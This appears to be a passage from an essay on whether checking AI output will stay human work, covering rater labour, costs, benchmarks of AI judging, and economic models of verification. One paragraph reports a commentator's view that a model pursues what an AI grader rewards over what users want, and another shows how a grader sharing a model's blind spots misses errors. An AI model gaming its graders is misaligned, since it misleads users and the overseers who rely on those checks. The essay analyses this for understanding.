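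The growing demand for specialist chatbot raters may be a sign of such a shift. It is hard to tell from closures such as Sama's how many general raters have lost work to machines, because a client can move the same work to another vendor. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) similarly sees a trend from producing work to judging it in experiments and among early adopters, but not yet an established change in the wider labour market.

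Economists disagree about how much skill human checkers will need. Demirer and colleagues write that a firm may hire one worker, possibly a less skilled one, to verify the output of many automated steps. Catalini and colleagues expect the money to go to the most experienced experts. Both could be right about different products, since a checker needs medical training to judge whether a treatment plan is safe but only good eyesight to compare a total with a photograph.

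### Models that grade other models

A model can take over a check if it is cheap and accurate enough, but AI checking is not always cheap. *VEX-Bench* (2026), a test built from misinformation written by language models, compares the cost of writing an article with the cost of having an AI agent fact-check it. With one model, Sonnet 4.5, writing an article cost an average of 1.38 cents and checking it cost 17.89 cents. With the cheapest writing models, checking cost more than 100 times as much as writing.

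The 17.89 cents that the automated check cost would buy 43 seconds of a rater's time at $15 an hour, or almost nine minutes at the $1.22 an hour that Egyptian platform workers earned on average. Before the platform's fees, a person in Cairo might therefore still be cheaper than the machine for a short article, though these figures don't show which of them would be more accurate. Web searches made up 11.50 of the 17.89 cents, so even if the price of running the model fell by 90 percent, the check would still cost about 12 cents.

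As far as accuracy goes, whether AI will go on needing human checkers depends heavily on what is being judged. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could pick the better of two AI safety research proposals. An AI model wrote 135 proposals, and ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5. The researchers worked alone first, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals in which a researcher who felt confident had scored one at least two points above the other.

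The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, chose the same proposal as that researcher 60 percent of the time. Every other model was close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. The team estimates that other researchers would have agreed with that researcher 77 percent of the time. Fable 5 reached 60 percent only at its maximum reasoning effort and scored 48 percent at low effort.

Some of the models' mistakes came from biases that have little to do with research. Swapping the order of the two proposals shifted the models' stated preferences by up to 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to.

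The human score deserves some caution too. Baig and colleagues found that researchers agreed with each other only 53 percent of the time before their discussions, counting judgements of any confidence. The 77 percent figure covers cases the team selected because someone had a clear favourite. Researchers had about ten minutes for each proposal, including the discussion. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* doubted that this was long enough to form a considered opinion, and also doubted that the models had enough resources. Because models are scored on agreement with the researchers, a model with better judgement than theirs would lose marks whenever it was right and they were wrong.

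Models do much better at a related skill, designing experiments. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested this on eight open-ended AI research problems, with a separate AI agent writing the code and reporting the results. The best model, Opus 5.5, scored 2.3 relative to the best human attempts, where 2 means reaching the expert's result with half the computing time for experiments. The plausible range is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37. A model's run cost about a thirtieth as much as an expert's.

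The difference is probably feedback. An experiment shows whether an idea worked, so a model can try another if it fails, but a proposal that nobody has carried out gives no such result. If so, machines will first take over the checks that have quick, definite answers, such as whether the net and tax on an invoice add up to the total. There is no such test for a chatbot's advice to a grieving widow.

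Even a good machine grader can miss many mistakes if it resembles the model it grades. Suppose the model gets 5 percent of outputs wrong. A grader that misses one mistake in ten, independently of the model, leaves 0.5 percent of outputs wrong. Suppose instead that 60 percent of the mistakes come from a blind spot the grader shares, and it still misses one in ten of the others. It then misses 64 percent of all mistakes and leaves 3.2 percent of outputs wrong. It also flags only 1.8 percent of outputs instead of 4.5 percent, so the company would think the model had improved.

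Models may also learn what graders reward. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, writes that GPT-6.2 Astra seems very good at pursuing what an AI grader will reward, which may not be what the user wanted. This is one commentator's impression of a new model, but another AI grader would be least likely to catch this kind of error.

A company can find such errors by having people grade a random sample. As with voice assistants, a sample of 400 gives a fair estimate however many users the product has. For a product with ten million outputs a day, that is 0.004 percent of them. But every product needs its own sample, and every language and major update probably does too. If 10,000 products each had 400 outputs graded a day, at a minute apiece, the work would occupy about 8,900 people. Demand for checkers would then depend on how many different things AI does,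 and hardly at all on how much of each it does. The permanence argument is strongest here, because new uses would create work even if old uses needed almost none.

### Economic models of scarce verification

Catalini and colleagues' larger claim is that human verification will limit how much the economy gains from AI. Their model compares two costs for each task. The cost of automating it is

H/(K × D)

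where H is how much information the task involves, K is computing power and D is the available knowledge and data. The cost of verifying the result is

w × t/S

where w is the checker's wage, t is how long it takes for the truth to come out, and S is the checker's experience. A company can safely automate a task if automation costs less than a worker and verification costs less than the most the company is willing to pay for it.

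Each time computing power doubles, the cost of automation halves and the cost of verification stays the same. After enough doublings, AI can cheaply do many tasks whose results nobody can afford to check. How long a mistake takes to surface makes a large difference. An overpaid invoice may be noticed within weeks, but a bad investment can look good for years, and in this model whoever verified it is responsible the whole time.

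The argument relies heavily on several assumptions, one of which is that experience raises a checker's wage faster than their speed. If a checker with four times the experience works four times as fast but earns eight times as much, each check costs twice as much. If they earn only twice as much, each check costs half as much, and hiring better checkers solves part of the problem.

The model also treats unverified AI work as adding nothing to production. That may be reasonable for a bridge design, but an invoice reader that is right 98 percent of the time saves a clerk a lot of typing even if nobody checks it. And when a check becomes a measurable test, such as a program that confirms that the numbers add up, the model reclassifies it from verification to ordinary work that machines can do. Human verification is therefore scarce partly by definition, because any check that machines learn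 to do no longer counts as verification.

The effort of checking depends on the author as well as the checker. *Epistemic Infrastructures* points out that an author organises an argument once, while every later reader has to check it again, so a small improvement in the original saves effort many times over. If an engineer spends an hour adding a box around the total on the invoice, and the box saves reviewers one second each time, the time saved equals that hour after 3,600 invoices.

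*NOVA* (2026), a mathematical study of how AI might discover new knowledge, contains a simpler version of the bottleneck. Suppose a laboratory has $100, an AI model generates ideas for 1 cent each, and testing an idea costs $1. The laboratory can generate and test 99 ideas. Making generation free would raise that to 100, while halving the cost of testing instead would raise it to 196. This assumes the laboratory tests every idea. If it discards unpromising ones first, the best way to split the budget between generating and testing depends on how good it is at spotting them.

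The tester in that example could be a person, a computer program or a machine in a laboratory. A shortage of verification is a reason to spend more on it, and that money could pay human checkers or fund ways to replace them.

Catalini and colleagues expect specialists who validate AI output to be among the first to lose their jobs, because their corrections train the AI that replaces them. They also expect companies to cut back on checking wherever nobody makes them pay for failures. A company whose outputs are full of mistakes can still choose not to hire checkers because the losses fall on its customers.

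### What "only people can judge" could mean

If the claim is about ability, it is already false for arithmetic on invoices, probably still true for choosing between research proposals, and likely to become false for more tasks as models improve. People are also less able than the claim suggests. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites a 2022 survey by Green of 41 government policies that require human oversight of algorithms. Green concluded that people largely can't provide the oversight these policies require, and that the policies can give a false sense of security.

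The claim could instead be about responsibility. A language model can't lose a professional licence, as an auditor who signs a company's accounts can. *Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets* (2026) lists accountability among the kinds of work that are valuable because a human is present, and connects it to who bears the legal or professional risk. Because this reason depends on the law, it could persist however much AI improves. It could also preserve checks that, as Green found, don't work.

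But responsibility, which helps protect the jobs of auditors and doctors, does little for the person who corrected the invoice. They sign nothing, the customer doesn't know their name, and if the payment is wrong, the dispute is between the building firm and the software company. Data protection law might protect a few more jobs, but only for reviewers with real authority to change a decision. Insurance could weaken even this protection. Catalini and colleagues imagine companies that sell AI work with a guarantee and pay when it goes wrong. Such a company would need enough checking to price the risk, but it wouldn't need a person to check every output.

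Finally, the claim could be about whose preferences count. If a good answer is one that people like, only people can say whether it is good, however capable the AI grader is. A model can predict that most Kenyans will find a reply rude, but the prediction is right only if they do. Tastes also change, so a company would have to keep asking people.

An AI company wouldn't have to ask people to rate every reply, because a reward model already extends a few thousand human choices to millions of answers. Companies can also learn some preferences for free from what their users click on or ignore. Paid raters would still be useful for groups that the company doesn't yet serve, and for questions that users can't answer by clicking. A company might, for example, need 2,000 people from Nairobi for an afternoon every few months, which wouldn't be a full-time job for any of them.
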